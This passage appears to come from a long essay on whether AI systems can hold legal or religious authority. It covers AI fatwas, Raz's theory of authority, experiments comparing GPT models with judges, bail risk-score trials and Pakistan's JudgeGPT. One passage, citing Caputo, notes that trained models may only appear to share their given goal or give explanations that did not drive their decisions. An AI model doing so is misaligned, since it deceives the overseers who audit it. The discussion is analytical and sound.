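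Turkey, which has a strong official body, shows the same decline. *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?* (Koru, 2026) tracks Google searches there for "caiz mi" ("is it religiously permitted?"). These rose steeply from the mid-2000s, as people looked up loans, organ transplants and shellfish. The state's Presidency of Religious Affairs, the Diyanet, offered answers, but they appeared alongside those of independent websites, and YouTube clerics were more entertaining. Searches have fallen in the 2020s, and Koru guesses that the questions have moved to chatbots. The search data can't confirm this because they cover only Google.

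Because of this history, many people's alternative to a chatbot is an anonymous website rather than a mufti who knows their family. Koru describes a dispute between writers who expect LLMs to bring the public back towards expert opinion and others who expect them to weaken institutions further. A chatbot that repeats the mainstream position of a school of law could bring a Turkish user closer to the Diyanet's position than YouTube did, although the Diyanet would have no control over its later answers.

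Still, licensed scholars can be held to account for their rulings in a way that the websites cannot. In 2007 Izzat Atiyya, head of the hadith department at al-Azhar University in Cairo, issued a fatwa that a woman could be alone with a male colleague if she had breastfed him at least five times. Tsourlaki presents this as a failure to control who issues fatwas, but Atiyya was a senior academic at one of the most respected institutions in Sunni Islam. His credentials did not prevent the error, but they meant that people knew whom to complain about, and he had to retract the fatwa. The UAE Fatwa Council's warning, reported by Ata (2026) in *Seeking a fatwa?*, partly concerns anonymous accounts, where nobody can be made to retract a ruling.

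Many people also still want to speak to a scholar. Dubai's department gave more than 92,000 fatwas in the first half of 2026, over 86,000 of them by telephone, according to Al Bayan's report on Dubai's fatwa service (2026). Only about 4,900 were electronic, and they took two and a half days on average. That is about 27 a day, few enough for a team of muftis to read properly, whereas a free worldwide platform might receive that many every minute.

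### What a tested model could supply

The chain of licensed scholars certifies that a scholar knows the law, gives him the standing to rule, and identifies who is to blame if a ruling is wrong. The same person usually has the knowledge, the standing and the responsibility, so religious authorities have rarely had to say which matters most.

A tested model could supply much of the certified knowledge. Examiners could give it thousands of questions that respected muftis have answered, far more than any teacher could put to a student, and leave out a crucial fact in some of them to see whether the model asked for it. Good results would answer most of the 2025 fatwa's complaints about accuracy and some of those about circumstances. But an ijaza goes to a person, whereas a model's certificate would cover only the version tested. Examiners would also have no obvious way to test for uprightness,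 which Ibn al-Salah required of a mufti. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif 2026), published by Jordan's fatwa department, lists among the risks the lack of any check on the qualifications behind an answer, which testing would at least provide.

Showing where an answer came from is harder. A program like Virtual Ifta can return a stored fatwa by a known mufti, which preserves something like an isnad (chain of transmission), but he wrote it for somebody else. An LLM can write an answer for a particular person, such as a man who shouted at his wife last night, but no scholar has considered that answer. Dubai currently avoids choosing between the two by having a mufti adopt the draft, which works only if he would have noticed a mistake in it.

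Even if an AI system passed every test of its rulings, a religious community would have no one to blame for a wrong one. In *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç* (2026), a Turkish-language essay on AI and belief, the theologian Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour accepts that an AI system may one day seem more knowledgeable than any scholar. But he argues that people can delegate tasks, not their moral accountability, and that a person who asks for guidance still wants to know who stands behind the answer, who will account for any harm and who will be responsible before God. On this view, a company could compensate a user whose marriage had ended over a wrong answer, but it could not take a mufti's place at the last judgement. Someone who does not share the belief can still see its practical value, since a mufti who expects to answer for every word has a reason to admit when he doesn't know.

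The requirements for religious authority differ by tradition. The Sunni conditions exclude a program because it is not a Muslim with legal responsibility for its acts. A fatwa institution could still let a model answer in its name, as Britain lets a computer decide benefit claims, but the authority to rule would remain with the institution. Catholics do not acquire teaching authority through knowledge, so improving a model would not bring it closer to having that authority. Shia believers help create a marja by following him, but he must also be a living person of upright character, so a chatbot could not become one even if millions of people followed its answers. A Jewish posek comes closest to earning authority through performance, because other rabbis accept his rulings when they find them learned and persuasive, but they also expect him to live by the law he interprets.

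## The view that a model may hold authority if it rules well

Rabbis accept a posek's rulings partly because the rulings are good. On the fourth view, a good enough record of rulings would be enough to give anyone authority, human or not. If a model interpreted "good cause" more accurately than officials and tribunals do, it would have a claim to decide Marta Lind's case, and she would have a reason to accept its answer.

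### Obeying for one's own reasons

The best philosophical support for this view comes from Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which he called the service conception, sets two conditions:

- **Normal justification.** People act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they work things out alone.
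- **Independence.** On the matter in question, getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.

A patient who follows her doctor's dosage instructions probably meets both conditions. Someone who lets a dating company choose his wife fails the second, even if the company would choose better than he would.

Raz also thought that an authority's decision replaces the reasons behind it, which he calls pre-emption. His example was two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Once she has weighed the reasons on each side and ruled, they should do as she says and stop reconsidering the case themselves. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that such a decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others".

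A model could meet these conditions for the official who handles Lind's claim. He already has a reason to apply the statute correctly, and nobody thinks it is important in itself that he decide what "good cause" means. Suppose that, in 100 claims with a clear legal answer, he would get 20 wrong and the model would get 5 wrong. If he substitutes his own view whenever he disagrees with the model, he will still get 20 wrong. He can do better than the model only if he can usually tell which disagreements are its mistakes. If he can't, Raz's theory implies that he should follow the model. The Colombian and Quebec courts, by contrast, insist that judges reach their own conclusions.

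The theory fits Lind's case less neatly. Raz compares obeying an authority with judging for oneself, but Lind would never have decided her own claim, and her alternative to the model is an official. If the model and the official both read the statute better than she does, both pass Raz's test, and his conditions alone don't settle whether she may insist on the official.

Raz also had people in mind, since he held elsewhere that a directive can bind only if it is, or at least purports to be, somebody's view of how others should act. A calendar has no authority over its owner, even if it is a more reliable record of appointments than the owner's memory. Defenders of the fourth view can reply that an LLM, unlike a calendar, states a conclusion about the case and gives reasons for it. They disagree with Tasioulas about whether that makes the conclusion somebody's view.

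### Choosing a machine as arbitrator

Raz's arbitrator also has authority for a simpler reason, that both sides chose her. People in a private dispute can take it to an engineer with no legal training, and courts will usually enforce the engineer's decision. It is hard to see why they couldn't choose a model instead if they wanted a quick, cheap answer.

The American Arbitration Association offers something close to this for construction disputes. When it launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025, both sides had to opt in, the system took only cases that could be decided on documents, and a human arbitrator reviewed its draft before issuing the award. California's new ban on arbitrators delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI may stop parties there from giving the AI a larger role, even if both want to.

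Parties can consent to be bound by a model even if it rules badly, just as two firms can agree to settle an unpaid invoice by tossing a coin. But consent binds only the people who gave it, and it means little if they didn't know what they were accepting. American courts rarely overturn an award because the arbitrator misread the law, so a party that agrees to arbitration gives up most of its chance to correct a mistake and ought to know a good deal about the arbitrator first. Some promoters of AI arbitration make that difficult. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, complain that the people behind one system, Arbitrus.AI, praise its abilities without describing its design, training data or prompts.

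Lind has not agreed to anything. Her agency could let her choose between an AI ruling tonight and an official's ruling in eight months, but if she needs the allowance to pay her rent, she could hardly choose to wait.

### Volokh's competition

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the Nevada immunity case, has proposed a test of whether a model rules well. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) imagines software that writes legal briefs well enough to beat human lawyers, and suggests the same technology could write judgments. If its opinions regularly beat human judges' in competitions, he argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge, provided it was safe from hacking. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), a panel of people would compare the opinions, and Volokh found it hard to justify preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

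The argument is persuasive partly because we already treat human judges this way. Appeal courts can't observe a trial judge's thinking, so they read her reasons, and whoever promotes her does much the same. Anyone who demands more of a machine has to explain why written reasons are enough for a human judge.

One explanation is that a persuasive opinion may be wrong. A skilled advocate can write a convincing opinion for either side, and the panel might reward style. Giving the panel the whole file would help, since readers who had seen Lind's letter would be less impressed by a judgment that ignored her library. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* rejects the approach altogether and opposes AI judges even if they could accurately predict what a good human judge would decide.

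Something like Volokh's competition has already taken place on a small scale. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which law professors preferred an LLM's answers to students' contract law questions over other professors' answers. Posner and Saran's own experiments are closer to judging than that study is.

### A war-crimes appeal

Posner, a law professor, and Saran, an independent researcher, gave models cases that other researchers had designed for real judges. In the first, 31 American federal judges had each decided an appeal based on a case from the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal. A military leader had supplied an allied force that committed atrocities, and the judges had to say whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

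Some judges in the experiment read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied the defendant. He was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude afterwards had no obvious bearing on his guilt, but it influenced the judges, while the precedent did not. When the same researchers gave the case to 91 law students, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

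GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, decided the case 100 times and behaved like the students. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful Croat, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Three judges also gave reasons that supported the opposite of their verdict, which GPT-4o never did. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. In 12 of the reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and the other two both used GPT-4.1.

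Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. They told it that real judges feel sympathy, but its verdicts showed no sign of sympathy. When they told it to be a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should depart from a rule that leads to a bad result, GPT-4o wrote moral and policy arguments for the verdict that precedent already required.

Posner and Saran suspect that the model was the worse judge, because hardly anyone would rather have students than judges. That inference is weak because it assumes that the judges' experience improved their decisions in this case. They upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal, which is hard to explain as wisdom. With 31 judges spread over four versions of the case, it may have been chance. The comparison is also limited because the precedent was only persuasive, so judges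 were free to disagree with it, and because GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents, which it could not take in whole.

### Kansas or Nebraska?

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

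The friend has since moved, and she sues him in his new state. If that state is Wyoming, the judge must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident.

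The experiment's designers wrote eight versions of the case by varying three things. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas while the friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-5 25 times, for 200 runs in total. GPT-5 applied the law that the designers counted as correct every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or the judges.

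Each row of the table combines the two versions that differ only in who was more sympathetic.

| Court | Accident in | Friends lived in | Law counted as correct | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
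| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Ten of the 13 judges given Wyoming's firm rule applied it correctly. The other 48 judges had South Dakota's looser standard, and only 22 of them chose the expected law.

Posner and Saran point out a confound in the original design that makes it hard to conclude that judges obey rules more than standards. Wyoming's and South Dakota's laws differ both in how firm they are and in which state's law they select. Perhaps the judges thought it sensible to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, whatever their own court's approach. In that case they would have done better in Wyoming even if its law had been as loose as South Dakota's.

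Posner and Saran also suspect that the judges disliked the cap. The judges applied Nebraska law 69 per cent of the time, although it was the expected answer for only 54 per cent of them. Both Wyoming judges who wrongly declined to apply Kansas law invoked a public policy exception.

### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran are not sure that the judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were wrong. The state's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and the materials let a court consider which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. The standard arguably invites that kind of reasoning, but GPT-5 applied it as a fixed rule in all 100 of its South Dakota runs.

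Legal realists think that judges who bend a rule to avoid an unjust result help the law develop and keep the public's trust. If the realists are right, Posner and Saran write, a model's strict rule-following might endanger the rule of law.

The judges' written explanations weaken this defence. In South Dakota, 26 judges departed from the expected answer, and 14 of them said that the two friends lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, but the standard depends on where they lived when the accident happened. The 14 judges had made a mistake that was of no use to the law. A careful clerk would probably have caught it, but in the experiment the judges had no clerks and only 50 minutes. Courts don't usually work under such conditions, but a benefits official with forty files to get through might.

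Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the expected law in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90, o4-mini in 79, Llama 4 Maverick in 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota run right and every Wyoming run wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the friends had lived. It was consistently misreading one state's law, but an agency that looked only at the average would think it was guessing.

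That kind of consistency is a danger even with better models. Two hundred runs of GPT-5 are more like one judge answering 200 times than like 200 judges. When human judges read a standard differently, the losing parties appeal and a higher court settles the point. If every court used the same model and it applied South Dakota's standard wrongly, no disagreement between courts would expose the error.

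Strict rule-following looks best where a ruling legally depends on one measurable question. Posner and Saran describe a study of bail in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The study estimated that an algorithm could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime, which the law did not allow. Few laws are that simple, and Posner and Saran would limit AI rulings to minor disputes under mechanical rules, with human judges able to review them.

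### The reliability gap and the epistemic gap

In the Kansas and Nebraska case, the designers had decided in advance which answer was right. The American law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein tested models on disputes over ambiguous wording, where no such answer existed. They argue that there are two gaps in proposals by judges and scholars to use LLMs to interpret contracts and statutes.

Grimmelmann and colleagues first describe a reliability gap, in which changes that should not matter can reverse a model's answer. In one example, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew her petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Two supporters of using LLMs had found that an OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. That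 model is no longer available, and when Grimmelmann and colleagues put the question to its replacement, a version of GPT-3.5, it favoured the first filing by more than 2 to 1.

GPT-3.5 also leaned towards the first filing when its answer began one way and towards the second when it began another. When the researchers offered the two dates as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet chose A more than 90 per cent of the time, whichever date that was. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to the order, but the parties' names affected its choice. When Jennie had filed and Mark would have to pay, it immediately chose the second filing 18 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the names, that rose to 49 per cent.

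They also repeated the questions that Judge Newsom had asked ChatGPT about landscaping and trampolines, and got the opposite answer. ChatGPT first defined "landscaping" and then said whether a trampoline counted. Its definition varied slightly between runs, and when it included the words "ordinary meaning", the odds of ChatGPT saying that a trampoline counted fell by about 30 per cent.

Posner and Saran summarise an experiment that found similar problems. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave invented legal disputes to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 and asked which side should win. Some of the models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half of the disputes, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness.

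All of these models are well behind the best ones now. GPT-5 still followed the expected law in every run when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions and told it that it was in an experiment, so the reliability gap has probably narrowed. But GPT-5 had full briefs and a question with an expected answer, while Lind's case is more like the prenuptial agreement, which was ambiguous. A newer model might give her the same answer every time, which would be fairer than a lottery but would not show that the answer was right. Grimmelmann and colleagues note that anyone can get repeatable results by fixing one model and one prompt, but that each such arbitrary choice strengthens their second objection.

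The second objection, the epistemic gap, is that the method may not measure what its users think it measures. The researchers compare it to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. Even a large, careful and perfectly repeatable survey would show only what cereal buyers believe. An LLM produces text that is likely to follow the question, and supporters of the method need to explain why that text is evidence of what a contract means.

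The same objection applies to Volokh's competition. A well-argued judgment used to be evidence that somebody had worked through the materials, because there was no easier way to produce one. An LLM can write a persuasive judgment without doing that work, so Grimmelmann and colleagues think the quality of the writing is no longer good evidence that anyone has done it.

This is a serious problem for a test that relies on a panel's impression of an opinion. It is less serious for a test like Klerman and Spamann's, which varies the facts and checks whether the answer changes when it should. Swapping the state of the accident with the state where the friends lived correctly reversed GPT-5's answer in both courts, while changing which friend was more sympathetic did not affect it. A model that responds to the relevant facts and ignores the others does much of what we want from a judge, however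 it works internally. Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 had memorised the experiment. When they asked where the materials came from, it could not identify the source and several times wrongly credited the law professor Cass Sunstein.

Grimmelmann and colleagues do not claim the gaps are permanent. They discuss how an AI's output could come to deserve weight in court through experimental validation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a method fail.

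### Looking inside the model

Tests of this kind show what a model decides but not why. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that it may eventually be easier to find out why a model decided something than why an official did. Psychologists have shown that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgements. An official who refuses a claim may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, and a court can check only whether the stated reason is adequate. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model while it works on a case, and interpretability research tries to establish what that activity means. If it succeeds, a reviewer could look for signs that a model had really considered Lind's letter, or that its stated reason was a pretext.

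Caputo also hopes that training might instill an agency's legal goals in a model more directly than pay and promotion instill them in staff. Caputo hopes too that AI systems could check every decision another system makes, whereas human auditors have time for only a sample.

Caputo calls this part of the argument speculative. Current techniques give limited insight into large models, and experts disagree about when the findings are meaningful. Training can produce a model that pursues a goal nobody intended, or that only appears to share the goal it was given. An LLM's explanation of a refusal may cite factors that did not determine the decision, or evidence that is not in the file. Caputo would therefore have agencies check the citations and test whether the model treats similar cases as its explanation implies.

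His more immediate proposals do not depend on reading a model's internal activity. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it to a set standard. An agency would also have to go through public procedures when an update to a model in effect amended the rule it applied. For example, if a new version began to refuse everyone who had relied on unofficial advice, the agency could not treat the change as a software update, because the new version would have changed the meaning of "good cause".

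If interpretability worked, it would resolve much of Tasioulas's complaint about explanations that played no role in the decision. It would not settle Lind's case, because somebody would have to decide whether a library volunteer's advice was legally relevant before a reviewer could confirm that the model had considered only legally relevant facts.

### Knowledge without standing

A model that made fewer mistakes than any tribunal, and whose reasons inspectors could confirm, would have shown that it knows the law. The remaining objection, which Himma puts in his title, is that being smarter than someone does not give you a right to tell them what to do.

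A professor of benefits law may understand "good cause" better than the tribunal, but she can't make the agency pay anyone. Raz's defenders reply that part of a public authority's job is to get people to act together on one answer, and obeying the professor would not achieve that because nobody else is following her. This is a good reply, but it means that accuracy alone has not given her authority. A model would also need institutions and people who treated its answers as final.

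*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes the broader criticism that Raz's test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. An elected parliament's tax law binds even an economist who could have designed a better one. The economist's version would not bind anyone until parliament adopted it, even if it were better for everybody. Posner and Saran raise the related worry that voters are unlikely to accept a machine as their judge if they lack the kind of influence over it that they have over the appointment of judges.

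For people like Lind who never agreed to an AI ruling, then, the authority would have to come from legislation. Caputo's earlier paper, on letting AI systems help govern AI, gives some idea of what that legislation should contain. American courts expect Congress to be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance, and the paper suggests that people should make the most consequential decisions themselves or closely supervise them. It also recommends public participation. American agencies generally have to announce a proposed rule and consider public comments, partly because the people affected know things that officials don't.

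That last requirement would be useful in Lind's country. Before a model began to rule on late claims, the agency could publish the model's planned instructions, including one that unofficial advice never counts. Librarians could then point out that their volunteers hand out the agency's forms and sometimes get the rules wrong. Whether or not the agency changed the instruction, it would have considered the point before Lind applied.

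A legislature that went through all this could give a model's rulings the same force as an official's, and the model's accuracy would be a good reason to do so. The legislature would also need a way to notice if the model got worse, which requires people who can still tell a good reading of "good cause" from a bad one. Those people will be harder to find once officials have stopped deciding such cases themselves.

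## Do judges who use AI still decide for themselves?

An official who accepts whatever a system proposes has stopped deciding, even if the law still treats the decision as his. Researchers have tested whether this happens, mostly with American judges who see a risk score before they set bail or pass sentence. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's only evidence that the score had made no difference was the sentencing judge's own statement. An experiment can provide better evidence by showing judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others.

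### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an auditor at Marta Lind's agency finds that officials did what the program recommended in 900 of 1,000 late claims. She might conclude that they approve whatever is on the screen. But many late claims are easy, and an official who had never seen the screen would also refuse a man who simply forgot. To find out what the screen does, the agency could pick another 1,000 claims by lot, hide the recommendation and count how often officials happen to match it. Here are invented results for two agencies:

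| | Matches when officials see the recommendation | Matches when they don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 900 of 1,000 | 880 of 1,000 | 20 |
| Agency B | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 300 |

Agency A's officials would have reached nearly all the same results on their own, while agency B's program changed about three outcomes in ten. An auditor who looked only at agreement would miss this difference, because the rate was 90 per cent at both agencies.

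The difference in agreement is a minimum estimate of the program's influence. If seeing its recommendations led officials at agency A to follow them in 50 claims and irritated them into doing the opposite in 30, agreement would rise by only 20 claims, even though 80 decisions had changed. Officials may also learn what the program tends to recommend and apply it when the screen is blank, which would hide some of its influence.

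### A bail score in Wisconsin and Utah

The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without payment. The assessment gave the judge a score and recommended one or the other. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received a score, which made the assignment essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and was free to ignore the recommendation.

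Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received AI recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. That rate alone doesn't show how much the judges deferred, because they might have made many of the same decisions without the recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had, a rise of 5.6 points that is probably not due to chance.

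The same counts show where the rise came from.

| The tool recommended | Judge did the same without seeing it | Judge did the same after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The score had the most effect when it recommended cash bail, but even then the judge rejected its advice nearly half the time. Overall, about 25 per cent of people had to pay bail with or without the score. On these figures, the judge was still deciding, and the score influenced perhaps one case in eighteen. The true number could be higher, because the same judge handled the cases with and without the score and may have learned what the tool tended to recommend.

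Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the score reduced errors. They counted it as an error to release someone on a signature bond who then missed court or was arrested again, or to demand cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, because nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. But because cases were randomly assigned, both sets should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved. If the judge released fewer of them in one set, the judge must have demanded cash from more of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the two sets without knowing the total.

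Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference. Following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, particularly for non-white arrestees. Following Llama 3, an open LLM given the same facts the score uses, would have done the same. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it didn't have the police account. The results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

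A second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, shows the need for a comparison group better than my invented agencies do. Utah judges make the first decision on release from online files, without a hearing, which might be expected to make them rely on the score. Across the 9,855 cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), they were much harsher than the tool and often set cash bail when it recommended release. Their decisions matched its recommendation in about 42 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and 48 per cent when they had. The Dane County judge agreed with the score far more often and so looks more deferential, but seeing it raised agreement by about six points in both trials.

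Other places have had different results. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial in Polk County, Iowa, in which the score led judges to release more people without payment but also to set more high cash bonds, with no matching change in reoffending. In Travis County, Texas, decisions became more lenient after the county began supplying scores for three-quarters of defendants in 2013.

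### When scores do change decisions

Some of the clearest effects come from studies without random assignment that compare similar cases before and after a change or on either side of a cut-off. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, hoping to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But judges also departed from the tool's recommendations in consistent ways, showing more leniency than it advised to young defendants and less to black defendants. Imprisonment did not fall, and public safety did not detectably improve.

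In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Automation bias would suggest the opposite, with judges questioning the scores less as they got used to the tool. Virginia's judges may have tried the scores, learned little from them, and gone back to their old habits.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. The judges were responding to a label that somebody had attached to a range of scores, not to new information about the defendant. This supports the view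 that authority passes to the systems' builders more strongly than most risk-score research does.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases a man who then commits a robbery can point out that the official tool advised it. Similarly, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges in competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. These judges follow the advice to protect themselves from blame. This differs from automation bias, because they may know what they would decide if nobody were watching. The judge who signs the ruling is still publicly responsible for it, but can use the recommendation as an excuse.

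Judges who override a tool are deciding for themselves, but not always well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in one American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

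Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how the two groups seemed to differ. The successful judges were less likely to release people when the case files showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well. The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group was about half a dozen people.

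On Raz's theory, the unsuccessful judges should probably follow the algorithm, since they can't tell when it is wrong. But no judge knows in advance whether he is one of them. An institution could track each judge's overrides and tell him the results, though it would need years of cases to be confident about any one judge.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Laboratory experiments can test automation bias more directly, because researchers can make the machine wrong on purpose. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged legal cases from witness testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who had given their own verdict before seeing it were closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw it first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference wasn't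 statistically significant in the second, larger experiment.

Looking at the machine's answer first had a clear drawback and an uncertain benefit, at least for these volunteers. This supports the item on Quebec's checklist that asks judges whether they worked out an analysis before consulting the tool. The precaution is simple, but it gives up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only modest effects on real judges, add that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance. They caution that good studies exist for only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States, and that more than half of the 22 studies in one earlier meta-analysis had a serious risk of bias. They also call for research that follows judges for longer. Their review doesn't discuss Albright's Kentucky study, which points the other way for borderline cases. The review also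 excludes tools that generate documents, so it provides no evidence on whether judges defer to an LLM.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment with an LLM in a court system took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and assigned 1,559 trial judges at random to three groups:

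- 1,197 judges got the assistant and a course on how to use it in their work;
- 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 got the general course but no assistant.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, it searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes and gives the model the question and the ten best-matching passages. It also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that judges can neither see nor edit. The prompt tells the model to help with research, summaries, drafting and translation, to rely on current Pakistani law, and to cite only cases it has received. None of these instructions interprets a statute, and Mehmood and colleagues published the prompt in their paper. But the builders set terms that the judge signing a ruling can't inspect in the tool, and a later version could include an instruction about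 what a phrase means.

Training judges on JudgeGPT greatly increased their use of it. Those who took the JudgeGPT course logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had access to the assistant but took only the general course.

Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge, so to see whether judges resolved more cases, Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where many judges had received the assistant and its course in March 2024 with districts where few had. They estimate that the median district, where about a fifth of judges had received them, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had. That increase is 6.3 per cent of the average district's total. Judges who received the assistant and course didn't report working longer hours.

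That estimate is surprisingly large. If the other four-fifths of judges worked at their usual pace, the judges with JudgeGPT must each have resolved roughly 30 per cent more cases. Yet they sent a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, a period in which the average judge would decide about 1,000 cases. One prompt for every five cases could save a good deal of time if judges used the tool only for their slowest cases, but it would take more than one year of results to confirm a gain of that size.

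Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly, which is somewhat reassuring. But these appeals stay within the trial courts, where another judge hears them. Higher courts take years to rule, so Mehmood and colleagues can't yet say whether they will reverse more of the judgments written with JudgeGPT.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted before and after the training. They had a GPT model compare pairs of opinions by the same judge for clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinion better in 59 per cent of pairs from judges with the assistant and its course, and in 42 per cent of pairs from judges without it. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73 per cent). But a related model had helped to write some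 of the opinions, and the grader may favour that style. Mehmood and colleagues had also built the tool they were testing, and the judges were volunteers.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs are the most useful evidence of who was deciding. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the prompts by the role the judge seemed to give the machine. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT what the right decision was, or asked it to produce the reasoning or write an order without much input from the judge.

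Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use the assistant as an autonomous decision-maker. That is true of most prompts, but it is a generous description of the remaining fifth. Colombia's constitutional court bars judges from asking a chatbot how to resolve a case, and it would have objected to many of those prompts.

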